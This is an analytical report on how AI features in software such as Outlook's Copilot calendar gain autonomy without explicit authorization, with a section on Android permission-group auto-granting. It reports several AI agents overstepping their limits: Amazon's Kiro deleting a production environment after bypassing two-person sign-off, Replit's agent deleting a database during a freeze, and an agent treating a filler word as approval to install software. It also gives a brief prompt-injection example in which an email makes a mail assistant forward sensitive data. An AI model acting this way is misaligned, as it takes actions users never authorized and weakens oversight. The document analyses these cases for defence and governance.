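# Detecting silent escalation from assistant to autonomous agent inside one software product

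## What counts as a silent change from assistant to agent

Many programs for mail, calendars and documents now contain features that run on AI models. Some only advise, by pointing something out or drafting a reply for a person to send. Others act, and a feature that began by advising can start acting after a few updates. Silent escalation occurs when a program lets such a feature do more unsupervised than before, and no user or administrator explicitly authorized the change.

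Suppose that a calendar program has a feature for clashing meetings, and that it develops in five stages:

1. It flags the clash.
2. It proposes a new time for one of the meetings.
3. It moves the meeting after the user clicks a button.
4. It moves the meeting under a standing instruction, a rule that the user approved once and that lets the software take many later actions without asking again.
5. It moves the meeting by default, for everyone who has not turned the feature off.

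After any of the last three stages, the user sees the same thing on Monday morning, a meeting at a new time. The stages differ in whether the user clicked a button, approved a rule some months earlier, or did nothing to cause the change.

An *assistant* is software that proposes or prepares an action and leaves a person to carry it out or approve it. An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with or without approval of each one. A *tool* is a function that an AI model can call to read data or change something outside the conversation. The versions that flag and propose are plainly assistants, while those that work by rule or by default are agents. The one-click version fits both definitions, since the software makes the change and a person approves it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, defines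 four levels, and at the lowest an application serves purely for assistance and cannot start further actions without confirmation from users. This puts the line between assistant and agent after the click, which seems right because the click is the last moment at which a person has to look at the particular meeting.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

The calendar feature's functions, permissions and autonomy can each grow without the others. Its *functions* are the operations its developers built into it, such as searching for a free slot. Its *permissions* are technical rights to perform an operation on a resource, such as writing to a calendar. Its *autonomy* is how far it acts without a person starting, approving or watching the action.

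Flagging a clash requires one function and the right to read the calendar. Proposing a time also requires a function that searches for free slots, and perhaps the right to see when colleagues are busy. The one-click version adds a function that moves meetings, which needs the right to write to the calendar. Going from the click to the standing instruction, and then to the default, can require no new functions or permissions, because the developers only have to change when the software is allowed to use the ones it already has. An administrator who monitors only permissions would therefore be alerted when the one-click version is introduced, but not when the software starts moving meetings without a click.

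A similar division appears in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the list of security risks for language model applications published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. An add-on has excessive functionality if a developer chose it for reading documents but it can also delete them. It has excessive permissions if it only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also change records. It has excessive autonomy if it deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

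The foundation's longer example shows that each property has its own remedy. A personal assistant app has access to a mailbox to summarize incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends an email written to make the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, using a login that only permits reading, or making the user review every draft and press "send". In the August 2026 edition of the list, Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

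OWASP's test, though, is whether an app needs its functions, while the test for silent escalation is whether anyone authorized the change. These tests can give different results. The mail app had more functions than it needed from its first day, but it never escalated. A calendar feature that starts moving meetings by default may work very well and satisfy most of its users, but it has still escalated silently because nobody authorized the change.

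Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to see, because developers can change it without changing anything else about the software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask, even though the calculator agent has far less power to change anything.

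In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly documented failures in the interaction between people and AI agents. They concluded that what a person could know, see, stop and undo depended critically on how much the agent completed between the points where the user was involved. They also concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. They found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or background execution consistently, which makes published reports a poor basis for counting silent escalations.

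The usual safeguard for permissions is *least privilege*, the principle that a program should hold only the access its current task requires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its *least privilege* entry, puts the limit at "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". In the calendar example, a feature that only proposes times should not have write access. A reviewer who finds such access has found *permission creep*, the build-up of access beyond what a task needs or beyond what anyone knowingly granted. But moving a meeting requires write access whether or not somebody clicked first, so the one-click version and the default version can both satisfy least privilege. OWASP's agent-security group has a companion term, "least agency", which the security vendor ThreatLocker explains as avoiding unnecessary autonomy.

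### Levels of autonomy

Scales for this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later case in which a scale came to anchor regulation. For AI agents the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, whose essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Each level takes its name from the role that remains for the user:

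- **L1, operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on demand. It may suggest an action unprompted, but does not execute it until the user approves.
- **L2, collaborator.** User and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads, over longer stretches, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
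- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot get further alone or when a consequential action needs a signature. The user can specify beforehand which actions those are.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and keep the model, tools and computer the same each time. They did not classify a calendar feature, so its placement below involves some judgment.

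| Version of the feature | Calendar access it needs | What starts a move | What the user approves | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a clash | Read | The user acts alone | No software action | L1 |
| Proposes a time | Read | The user acts alone | No software action | L1 |
| Moves after a click | Read and write | The click | Each move | L1 |
| Moves under a standing instruction | Read and write | A clash that fits the rule | The rule, once | L4, or L5 if the rule reserves no cases for approval |
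| Moves by default | Read and write | Any clash | Nothing | L5 |

The one-click version belongs at L1 even though the user only approves, because the user decides every move, whereas an L4 approver deals with the exceptions. The feature then goes straight from L1 to L4 or L5, presumably because moving a meeting is too small a task to share or consult about. L5 is also an imperfect fit, since a calendar user can move the meeting back to its old time and an L5 observer can't, though by then the other participants may already have rearranged their day.

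The labels need care because other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, presents the user-centered scale from Feng and colleagues alongside one from Morris and colleagues that names the role of the AI. On the Morris scale, "consultant" describes an AI that takes a substantive part only when a person invokes it, whereas on the Feng scale it describes the user while the agent runs the project.

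A level applies to a particular action under a particular trigger, not to a whole product. The calendar assistant, for example, could be at L1 when a user presses its button but at a higher level when it runs overnight. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found large differences within single products. The chat window of ChatGPT Agent ranged from answering questions (L1) to acting independently on websites (L4), so users might not anticipate which requests would have real-world consequences. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, required approval of actions by default, but agents triggered automatically by an event could work in the background without it.

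The levels cannot show whether a user chose a feature's behavior. A user's standing instruction with no exceptions and a default with no exceptions are both L5, and the two features would behave identically from day to day.

### The test for silence

An escalation is silent if no one entitled to authorize the action did so under that trigger and with that degree of approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for a similar test that covers both whether an identity has permission to use an interface and what the agent should currently be allowed to do, under what constraints and with how much autonomy.

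An agreement may not cover a change in what the software does, when it acts or whether it asks first, and it may come from someone not entitled to give it. A user who agreed that the software may move meetings did not agree that it may cancel them. Permission to reschedule on request does not cover rescheduling whenever an invitation arrives, and accepting moves with a click does not cover moves made without one. Who is entitled to agree depends on whose affairs the action affects. An employee can decide about private appointments, and an administrator can usually decide for an organization, even if individual employees are then surprised. Neither the vendor nor the software can decide on their behalf. Entitlement is less clear for shared calendars. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the person who delegates is not always the only person affected, as when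 a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. Similarly, technical access to a colleague's meeting does not settle who may cancel it.

In practice, the test for a silent change from assistant to agent is the *authorization record*, the evidence of who approved which action, when and under which conditions. Three situations that can look alike to the vendor leave very different records.

A change can be public and still be silent in the sense that matters here. Suppose a vendor announces, in a release note that nobody reads, that a feature will now move meetings by default. The feature ships *default-on*, which means it is active unless a user or administrator turns it off. The vendor can fairly say that it hid nothing and that customers could have declined. But a customer who had read the note and agreed would also have done nothing, so inaction is no evidence of a decision. If an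 administrator reads the note, decides to leave the feature on and records the decision, the change is authorized, at least for the users that administrator answers for.

A broad earlier consent is harder to judge because the user did agree to something. For example, the user may have granted the right to "manage your calendar" when the feature only proposed times. Shi and DiFranzo draw on earlier work on delegation in which a user's broad intent does not count as permission for every act that follows from it. Wang and colleagues categorize this failure as "overextension of delegated authority", in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed and nobody renews or narrows it. They assigned 44 of their 695 incidents to this category, 28 of them at high autonomy, but these counts cover only what the press and the public reported and don't measure how often the problem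 occurs.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. The agent deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. The engineer's access was legitimate, but the requirement for a second person's approval did not carry over to the agent.

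A choice is explicit when a person entitled to make it sees what the software will do, what will trigger it and whether it will ask again, and agrees to that. A standing instruction can pass this test for the cases its wording covers. If a later update widens what the software counts as a clash, the instruction does not cover the added cases, and the test has to be applied again. Vague encouragement does not pass. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents an exchange in which an agent presented some software as the solution to a problem, and a bilingual researcher said "continué", a habitual filler for "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began in the same turn.

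### Attackers and disobedient models

Silent escalation need not involve an attacker, but like two better-known problems, it ends with software doing what nobody wanted. In classical privilege escalation, an attacker exploits a flaw in a program to gain rights they should not have. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer form, semantic privilege escalation, that needs no such flaw. An agent makes a sequence of tool calls, each within what it is allowed to do, but their combined effect exceeds the intended scope. A system that checks permissions one call at a time cannot detect this. It also misses silent escalation, for a simpler reason. Moving a meeting, for example, may take only one permitted call, made without a person's approval, which the permission does not require.

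The other problem is a model that oversteps its instructions. Wang and colleagues report that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during an explicit freeze on changes, and that OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization drift" for a gradual form of this problem, in which an agent exceeds its boundaries while trying to do a good job and every step seems reasonable. For example, it may access more data than the task covers or schedule follow-ups to a one-time job.

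In these cases the software departed from an instruction or a boundary, whereas after a silent escalation it does what its developers configured it to do. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* acknowledges that a system can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a human would be unlikely to approve. An incident can involve both problems, and Kiro's probably did, since the agent's access was inherited through configuration but the agent itself chose deletion as its method. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine the same product with a model that follows every instruction perfectly. The founder who used Replit's agent would not have lost the database, so that incident was a departure from instructions. The calendar user's meeting would still have been moved, which makes that case a silent escalation.

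## A documented case: Outlook's calendar from 2025 to 2026

Copilot is the AI assistant Microsoft has been building into Outlook, its mail and calendar program. In mid-2025, Copilot could draft an invitation for a user to check and send. By May 2026, it could accept, decline and move meetings while the user did something else, at least for customers with the right license and settings. Microsoft announced each step in writing, so this shift from assistant to agent is unusually well documented.

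Administrators of customer organizations learn about such changes from numbered notices in Microsoft's Message Center. Microsoft can edit a notice after publishing it, and the Message Center then shows only the newest text, but public archives keep the older ones. An archive of the calendar agent notice, Microsoft (2026), for example, holds both the original of April 30 and the version that replaced it on May 5. The archives, together with Microsoft's product roadmap, blog posts and support pages, give these dates:

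| Feature and notice | Notice published | Planned rollout | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Copilot Chat (MC1189914) | November 25, 2025 | Late November 2025 to late January 2026 | Launched by February 13, 2026 |
| Access to the whole inbox and calendar (MC1187671) | November 18, 2025 | Early January to late March 2026 | Began around January 20; launched by April 24, 2026 |
| Automatic rescheduling (MC1184999) | November 12, 2025 | Mid to late November 2025 | Rolling out on February 27, 2026 |
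| Automatic replies (MC1219796) | January 21, 2026 | Late January to early March 2026 | Available on March 9, 2026 |
| Calendar agent (MC1296874) | April 30, 2026 | Late April to early May 2026, early-access customers only | No sign of a general release by early December 2026 |

Microsoft did not release the features in order of autonomy. It announced automatic rescheduling first, and released it after chat scheduling only because it postponed the release by three months.

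### Requests in chat and access to the inbox

In 2025 the user still performed the last step. *Create a meeting from an email thread with Copilot* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a feature that turned an email conversation into an invitation with a title, an agenda and a list of attendees. The user could then review, change and send the invitation. *Copilot suggests how you should RSVP to meeting requests* (cloudscout.one, 2025) records a plan for Copilot to suggest an answer to an invitation, based on the meeting's importance and the user's availability and working hours.

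Scheduling in Copilot Chat shifted more of the work to the software. According to the notice reproduced in PupuWeb's *Schedule meetings directly in Copilot Chat* (2025), a user asks for a meeting with certain colleagues, and Copilot finds a time, books a room, drafts an agenda and sends the invitations. The feature was on by default for everyone with access to the chat and a Microsoft 365 Copilot license, which costs extra. Administrators didn't need to configure anything, their existing calendar policies still applied, and Microsoft let them decide whether to tell their staff. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Scheduling with Copilot* (2025), lists the feature as launched.

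Neither the notice nor the roadmap entry mentions whether Copilot asks before it sends an invitation, although that determines whether a person still checks each meeting. In a March blog post, *Copilot in Outlook*, Vargas (2026) explained that Copilot shows how each possible time fits on the calendar so that the user can confirm one. Being on by default therefore meant only that anyone with a license could ask Copilot to schedule a meeting, and it scheduled nothing for users who didn't ask.

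In mid-January 2026, Microsoft began to release a smaller feature that was also on by default and also needed a request each time. According to *RSVP to meetings directly in Copilot chat*, a copy of the notice on the website of the IT company itelio, users could tell Copilot to accept or decline an invitation, mark it as tentative, or remove a canceled meeting. They could also "follow" a meeting, which keeps their time free but lets them stay informed about it. Microsoft had planned to finish the rollout by mid-February and later moved that to the end of April.

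The change in inbox access affected a different group of users. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot Chat in Outlook would work from a user's entire inbox, calendar, meetings and other company data instead of a single email thread. This applied to people with an ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription and no Copilot license, and changed nothing for license holders. The five changes therefore did not all happen in turn to one typical user.

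Nobody had to turn the wider access on, and the notice mentions no switch for individual users. Administrators could manage Copilot Chat in Outlook through the Integrated Apps page of their admin center, but Microsoft required no action from them. Of the five changes, this one involved the least choice. It relied on what the organization had already decided about Copilot Chat, and an administrator could have objected in the 63 days between the notice and the start of the rollout. But the change increased only what Copilot could read, not what it did without being asked. The notice mentions that users could ask Copilot to "manage their calendar", but they still had to ask. Microsoft's *Copilot Chat in Outlook expands to reason over inbox* (2025) likewise describes the change only in terms of the data Copilot can draw on.

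### Automatic rescheduling

With automatic rescheduling, Copilot began to act without being asked each time. The feature moves personal appointments and one-to-one meetings that clash with something else on the calendar.

The rescheduling feature's release dates were hard to follow. According to the edit history in cloudscout.one's *Copilot can now automatically reschedule 1:1 meetings and personal events* (2025), Microsoft first expected to finish the rollout in late November 2025, then in late December, then in mid-January, but kept the start date at mid-November. It didn't move the start date to mid-February until its edit of January 30, 2026, which appears in itelio's *Copilot can now automatically reschedule 1:1 meetings and personal events*. An administrator who read the notice in December would reasonably have assumed that some employees already had the feature. On February 27, Microsoft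 product manager Foran (2026) announced in *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook* that the feature was rolling out.

Microsoft's support page explains the procedure:

1. The organizer opens an event, or a repeating series, and turns on a switch labeled "If conflicts arise, let Copilot reschedule this event". The switch covers only that event or series.
2. The organizer can select acceptable days and times for a move. This is optional.
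3. A conflict arises because the organizer accepts another event at the same time, or schedules or moves one there. The other event must have the status "Busy" or "Out of office". A tentative one does not trigger a move.
4. Copilot moves the meeting to the free time nearest to the original one, within the acceptable days and times.
5. The organizer finds a notification in Outlook, and the other person receives a meeting update.

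If an organizer skips the second step, Copilot chooses the range of times. According to itelio's copy of the notice, it will "pick intelligent defaults". Microsoft does not specify what these defaults are or whether the new time must also be free for the other person.

Copilot stops rescheduling an event after five failed attempts to find a free slot, or after moving the event five times. Microsoft explains the second limit by saying that an event that keeps moving is probably not a priority, and that moving it again might not be the right solution. Copilot also stops managing a meeting when the organizer adds a second attendee or someone forwards the invitation to more people, though conference rooms don't count as attendees. It doesn't manage events longer than five hours, events on shared calendars, events the organizer has marked as out of office, series that repeat less often than monthly,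 or series tied to a date such as the third of the month.

If the other person declines the meeting, Copilot sensibly leaves it where it is, because a refusal could mean either "cancel it" or "find another time". In each of these cases, the organizer gets a notification that Copilot is no longer managing the meeting.

Under these rules, the organizer's consent is unusually specific. The switch's label names the action and the trigger, and the switch applies to one meeting or series at a time. The organizer can look up what happened and move the meeting back. An earlier version of Microsoft's support page adds that only the organizer can turn the feature on. Turning it on is a standing instruction in the sense used above, and for the organizer it passes the test of an explicit choice.

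Some secondary accounts describe the feature as less autonomous. Collab365's *Copilot in Outlook reschedules clashing meetings automatically* reports that Copilot suggests an alternative time and users approve it with one click. That contradicts Microsoft's support page, which is the more authoritative source and describes no approval after the feature is switched on. A hands-on test in Chris Menard Training's *Auto-Reschedule Conflicting Meetings with Copilot in Outlook* supports Microsoft's account. Within a minute of a conflict appearing, Copilot moved a meeting from nine o'clock on a Monday to one o'clock on Tuesday, and the organizer did nothing further. However, a customer who commented on Foran's post had tried the feature three times, once with a doctor's appointment marked as out of office, and the meeting never moved.

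Menard's test also produced an email to the organizer with the old and new times. Microsoft's support page describes such emails as "coming soon", so the page may be older than the version Menard tried.

### What the other person learns

Attendees do not get this explanation. According to Microsoft, "attendees will not be aware that Copilot rescheduled the meeting". They receive the same update message as when the organizer changes the time by hand. Microsoft writes that it is thinking about how to improve this and invites suggestions.

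Suppose a manager turns the switch on for a weekly meeting with an employee and then accepts other invitations. The employee may receive several updates, each of which looks like the manager's decision to put something else first. That is partly true, because the manager accepted the other meetings, but the manager never looked at the employee's new time and may not have thought about the employee's meeting at all. An employee who would have objected to a time chosen by software might keep quiet because a superior seems to have chosen it.

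An organizer is normally entitled to move a one-to-one meeting, so none of this makes the move unauthorized. But the missing notice makes the attendee's mailbox unreliable as evidence. Anyone who later reconstructs events from it will find what look like five human decisions, when a person made one decision and the software then made five moves automatically. An organization is also unlikely to discover from an attendee's complaint that the software has begun to act by itself.

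Microsoft's earlier support page warned of another side effect. In classic Outlook for Windows, an organizer can change a meeting and choose not to send the attendee the change. If Copilot later moves that meeting because of a conflict, the update also includes the unsent changes. Microsoft advised people who often work this way not to use automatic rescheduling. An organizer who missed this advice would have approved moving a meeting and unknowingly approved sending edits they had deliberately held back. The current page does not repeat the warning.

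### Automatic replies

The automatic-reply feature lets a user give Copilot a rule in ordinary language, such as "Always decline meetings that conflict with existing meetings". Copilot then watches for matching invitations and answers them. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* explains that Copilot asks the user to confirm the rule before saving it. The rule then runs in the cloud, even when the user's desktop program is closed. Users can review recent actions, and change or delete a rule at any time.

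Outlook already had a setting that declined conflicting invitations automatically, but Copilot's rules can require more interpretation. The old setting checks whether two events overlap, while Copilot's rules, as Vargas describes them, can depend on the sender, words in the title and the user's working hours. The old setting can also act before Copilot has evaluated the user's other instructions, and Microsoft recommends using only one of the two.

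The notice in itelio's *Proactively RSVP to meetings and remove canceled meetings in Outlook* said that no administrator policies would change and that users would get notifications and a log of completed actions. Users would discover the feature mainly through an introduction inside Outlook, planned for a later date, so staff might learn about it in Outlook before their employer told them. cloudscout.one's *Proactively RSVP to meetings and remove canceled meetings in Outlook* (2026) records one edit, made a day after publication, which changed the feature's description only by adding a restriction to English.

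As with rescheduling, the user's authorization is clear, but an administrator's is less so. Each notice ends with a compliance section, and the one for automatic replies read "No compliance considerations identified." Three months later Microsoft published the calendar agent notice, which covers nearly the same actions and uses nearly the same example, about accepting meetings from one's manager. In that notice Microsoft answered "Yes" to whether the change altered the processing of customer data and to whether it introduced or significantly modified AI or agent capabilities. An administrator who read only the compliance sections would have concluded that the agent arrived in April, but Copilot had been answering invitations unsupervised since the winter.

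### The calendar agent notice

Microsoft announced the change openly on April 27, 2026, when Sareen (2026) wrote of the program in *Copilot in Outlook*, "Starting today, it's where Copilot works for you." The Message Center notice came only on the evening of April 30, although the rollout was due to start in late April. Administrators may therefore have had no warning of the calendar agent, whereas they had received two months' warning that Copilot would read more of the inbox.

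The rollout went only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program. In the notice, Microsoft says users can give standing instructions in Copilot Chat to accept, follow or decline meetings and to remove canceled ones. A new history view lists each action with an explanation.

According to the notice, the feature is "enabled by default" for users who have Copilot and may use agents, yet users must enable it by selecting "Allow Actions". These statements seem contradictory, but most likely the default controls whether the option appears and the button controls whether Copilot may act. After pressing the button, users still have to write an instruction before Copilot has anything to do. Copilot therefore won't act on the calendar of an eligible employee who ignores the feature. It would be unfair to report that Microsoft turned on an autonomous agent for everybody, although the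 notice's wording could easily be read that way.

The notice gives administrators no new controls and refers them to their existing policies on Copilot agents. According to Microsoft's overview, those settings include which types of agent an organization permits and which users or groups may interact with them. Suppose an administrator opened agents to all staff in 2025 so that they could look up the travel policy. In April 2026, if the organization belonged to Frontier, that decision also made staff with Copilot eligible for an agent that declines meetings. The notice offers no separate switch for an administrator who wants to allow travel policy lookups but not the declining of meetings. Agent settings also do not cover every built-in feature. According to Microsoft, two research tools, Researcher and Analyst, belong to the core chat and fall outside these settings.

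Microsoft also told administrators that existing policies, permissions and audit logging would not change. That is reassuring about security, but it also means that an administrator who monitored only permissions would have missed the rollout.

The agent acts only on the signed-in user's calendar, but declining an invitation also affects whoever sent it. The notice lists four kinds of action, none of which is moving a meeting. Topedia's *Agentic Outlook Calendar capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), by the systems engineer Tobias Asböck, repeats sample instructions from Microsoft that go beyond these four. In one, the user asks Copilot to schedule a weekly meeting with their manager and "Reschedule when conflicts occur". In another, the user asks it to move all of next week's meetings with direct reports to Friday afternoon. In both accounts, the history view groups actions as accepted,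 followed, declined and deleted, which leaves no obvious place for a moved meeting.

A user who types such an instruction has plainly asked for meetings to move, so the gap between the notice and the samples is not silent escalation. But an administrator who approved the feature based on the notice approved something narrower than what users could apparently request. Some of the samples also leave much to Copilot's judgment. To "follow all large meetings" unless they come from "my leadership team", Copilot has to decide what counts as large and who belongs to the team, because the instruction the user approved doesn't specify either.

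The archive's comparison of the two versions shows that on May 5 Microsoft (2026) replaced "Calendar Agent" with "Calendar Agentic capabilities" and adjusted the grammar around it. The permitted actions, the default and the "Allow Actions" button stayed the same. Whatever the reason for the new name, the software was still an agent by the definition used here.

### Changes up to December 2026

Microsoft continued to add features that only advise alongside the ones that act. VPN Central's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Outlook into an agent* describes an option from the April release in which Copilot reviews the coming days and suggests which meetings to decline or delegate. Classic Outlook was due to receive a new Copilot button in November 2026 that, according to Microsoft's *New Copilot entry point in Classic Outlook*, offers suggestions users can act on with a single click. Classic Outlook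 had lagged behind the newer version. itelio's *Smart Calendar available in Classic Outlook for Microsoft 365 Copilot users* reports that in July Microsoft dropped a separate Copilot calendar it was testing in classic Outlook and promised to build the features into the ordinary calendar over the following months.

Microsoft's more autonomous products were starting to work outside the calendar. In June, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* on Scout, an always-on agent that can schedule meetings and works across mail, files and chat. Scout has its own identity and acts within permissions set by users and their organizations. If other people can see that identity, it could in principle solve the problem of the misleading meeting update. On November 17, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that a product called Autopilot was beginning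 to reach Frontier customers.

Spataro also said that Copilot's new start page may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, the part of the product that takes on whole workflows. Copilot transfers the task only if the user agrees, so the user decides whether to go from using an assistant to using an agent.

### Explicit consent and earlier policy

Users explicitly authorized the actions Copilot took on their calendars by making a request, turning on a switch or approving a rule. Microsoft did not reach the last of the five stages described earlier, moving meetings by default. On this evidence, the calendar gained autonomy mostly through documented, opt-in steps, so the case is weak support for the claim that vendors make software autonomous in secret.

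Organizations agreed to much less. Microsoft relied on policies that administrators had set earlier for both the wider inbox access and the calendar agent, and told administrators that no action was needed. Unchanged settings do not show that an administrator considered the April notice, so an organization could show that it had authorized the agent only if it had recorded its decision.

If Microsoft added new kinds of action and treated an earlier click on "Allow Actions" as permission for them, users' consent would need to be checked again. The archived notice records no such change.

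## How one permission comes to cover another on Android phones

Microsoft rolled out several Copilot features under policies that administrators had set earlier. Android has applied a similar rule to individual users since 2015. Once a user lets an app do one thing, later versions of the app can gain related abilities without further approval from the user. Researchers have measured how often this happens across millions of apps.

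### Why Android groups permissions

Every Android app comes with a manifest, a file where the developer lists the permissions the app may need. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, when the user installs the app. It classes others, mainly those that expose private data such as messages or location, as "dangerous" and requires the user's consent for them.

Before Android 6, which Google released in October 2015, users had to accept every permission an app requested to install it. They also had to approve any update that added a dangerous permission. According to *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020), users either approved such updates without worrying about the implications or kept an outdated version of the app, and most developers got into the habit of requesting extra permissions in the first release so that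 they could use them later without asking users again.

Android 6 postponed the question until the app first needed a permission, and it sorted the dangerous permissions into groups. The SMS group, for example, contains the permissions to read, receive and send text messages, and the calendar group contains the permissions to read and change a calendar. Users answer once per group. According to *Permissions on Android*, a page of Google's Android Developers documentation, groups reduce the number of dialogs users see when an app requests closely related permissions. *Android permissions for system developers*, a Google guide hosted by AICP, the makers of an Android variant, says there are too many permissions for users to manage individually. Calciati and colleagues criticize groups but accept that grouping made permissions easier to use and that most users preferred it.

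### An update that adds the right to send texts

Suppose that an app reads text messages to pick up the one-time codes that banks send at login. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, use such an app to show how reading can turn into sending:

1. The first version declares READ_SMS in its manifest. When the app first needs to read a code, Android shows a dialog about text messages, and the user allows access.
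2. Android records that the app may read texts and that the user has approved the SMS group for this app.
3. The developer publishes an update whose manifest also declares SEND_SMS. The phone installs it automatically.
4. The updated app requests SEND_SMS. Android checks that the manifest declares the permission, that the app does not already have it, and that the user has approved its group.
5. All of this is true, so Android grants the permission without showing a dialog.
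6. In the phone's settings, the app's access to SMS appears as allowed, exactly as it did before the update.

The user sees no new prompt because Android requests consent for the whole permission group, and the user has already given it. A criminal who later buys or hacks the app can use it to send texts to premium-rate numbers at the user's expense.

The checks in step 4 come from *Towards a certified reference monitor of the Android 10 permission system* (De Luca and Luna, 2020), which presents a mathematical model of Android's rules, checked with proof software. De Luca and Luna proved that, in the model, Android can grant a permission automatically only if the user has approved its group. They also proved that an app can lose its last permission in a group while the group's approval remains, so Android can then grant it another permission from that group without asking. They say this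 may be deliberate, to avoid repeating the question, but they found nothing in the official documentation that settles it.

Once a user grants an Android app one permission, the system automatically grants the app's later requests for other permissions in the same group. Google documents this in Android Developers' *behavior changes*, using the example of an app that has permission to read files and later requests permission to write them. The system "immediately grants that privilege without prompting the user". Until Android 8, granting one permission also granted every other permission in the group that the app's manifest declared, whether or not the app had requested it. Google called this incorrect and fixed it for newer apps, but kept the automatic grant for later requests.

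The scope of the user's approval also depends on which permissions Google puts in the group. Google warns developers that permissions can change groups without notice. At one time, if Google moved a permission that an app already had into another group, the app could obtain the other permissions in that group, which the user might never have approved. The Android Open Source Project's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Test that changing groups prevents auto-granting* is a test that Google wrote to check that this no longer happens.

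Google can still add new permissions to a group that users have already approved. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission* (2026) reported in February that the Android 17 beta included a permission to reach computers, smart appliances and other devices on the local network. Google placed it in the group for nearby devices, which also covers Bluetooth. According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, users who have already granted an app a Bluetooth permission will not see a new prompt. A headphone app that was allowed to use Bluetooth in 2023 could therefore gain local network access without asking the user again.

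### Early studies

For *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took seven snapshots of Google's app store between October 2014 and June 2016 and compared the dangerous permissions that each app declared. Most apps received no update from one snapshot to the next. Among those that did, an average of 13.2%, or about 25,000 apps, added at least one permission each quarter, while 7.9% removed one. In a random sample, 18% of apps with more than a million downloads had added permissions, compared with 5% of the others, although only 202 apps in the sample were that popular.

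Apps added the permission to change a calendar more often than any other permission, and they also removed it most often. In 7,574 cases an app added it and then removed it again. Taylor and Martinovic suspect that developers were confused about what their apps needed, since a real feature would be unlikely to come and go within months. A reviewer who notices new write access to a calendar should therefore check whether any feature uses it.

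Taylor and Martinovic counted every added permission, including those that Android would ask the user about, whereas Calciati and colleagues counted only those that Android would grant automatically. They collected 2,865,553 app releases and compared each with the closest earlier release of the same app, looking for a new permission in a group that the earlier release already used. They found at least one such permission in about 17% of the apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, but only about 7% of those from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps.

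They then checked whether the apps used the permissions. In at least 56% of cases, the app contained code that used the permission and could run. They also tested 400 releases by hand and inspected the most suspicious ones. One was Good Habit, a quiz game meant to teach children good manners. Its version of August 9, 2016 requested access to the list of accounts on the phone, and the version of August 11 requested access to contacts, which belongs to the same permission group. The newer version sent the phone's entire contact list to a server.

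Other apps sent out the user's exact location and disclosed in their privacy policies that they collected it. Like an unread release note, this disclosure protected the developers but did not show that any user had agreed.

### The 2026 measurements

Akanji and colleagues repeated the measurement on a larger scale. They took 19.3 million app files from AndroZoo, covering almost 6 million apps and the years 2013 to 2025. Of these apps, 2,244,575 had at least two versions. A program compared the manifests of consecutive versions and flagged any new permission whose group the earlier version had already used. It flagged permissions in 381,026 apps, or 17%. Together these apps gained 928,452 permissions, an average of 2.44 each.

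The researchers also tested whether phones grant such permissions silently. On phones with Android 16, they installed a test app that declared one dangerous permission, approved that permission, and then updated the app to a version that declared another permission from the same group. They did this for all nine groups of dangerous permissions, and each time Android granted the new permission without a dialog or notification, and the settings showed no difference.

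The tests establish that the rule was still in force. The 17% is harder to interpret, because it covers additions of very different importance:

| Group | The app already declared | It added | Number of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Writing to shared storage | Reading from it | 177,685 |
| Storage | Reading from shared storage | Reading images | 104,765 |
| Location | Precise location | Approximate location | 47,818 |
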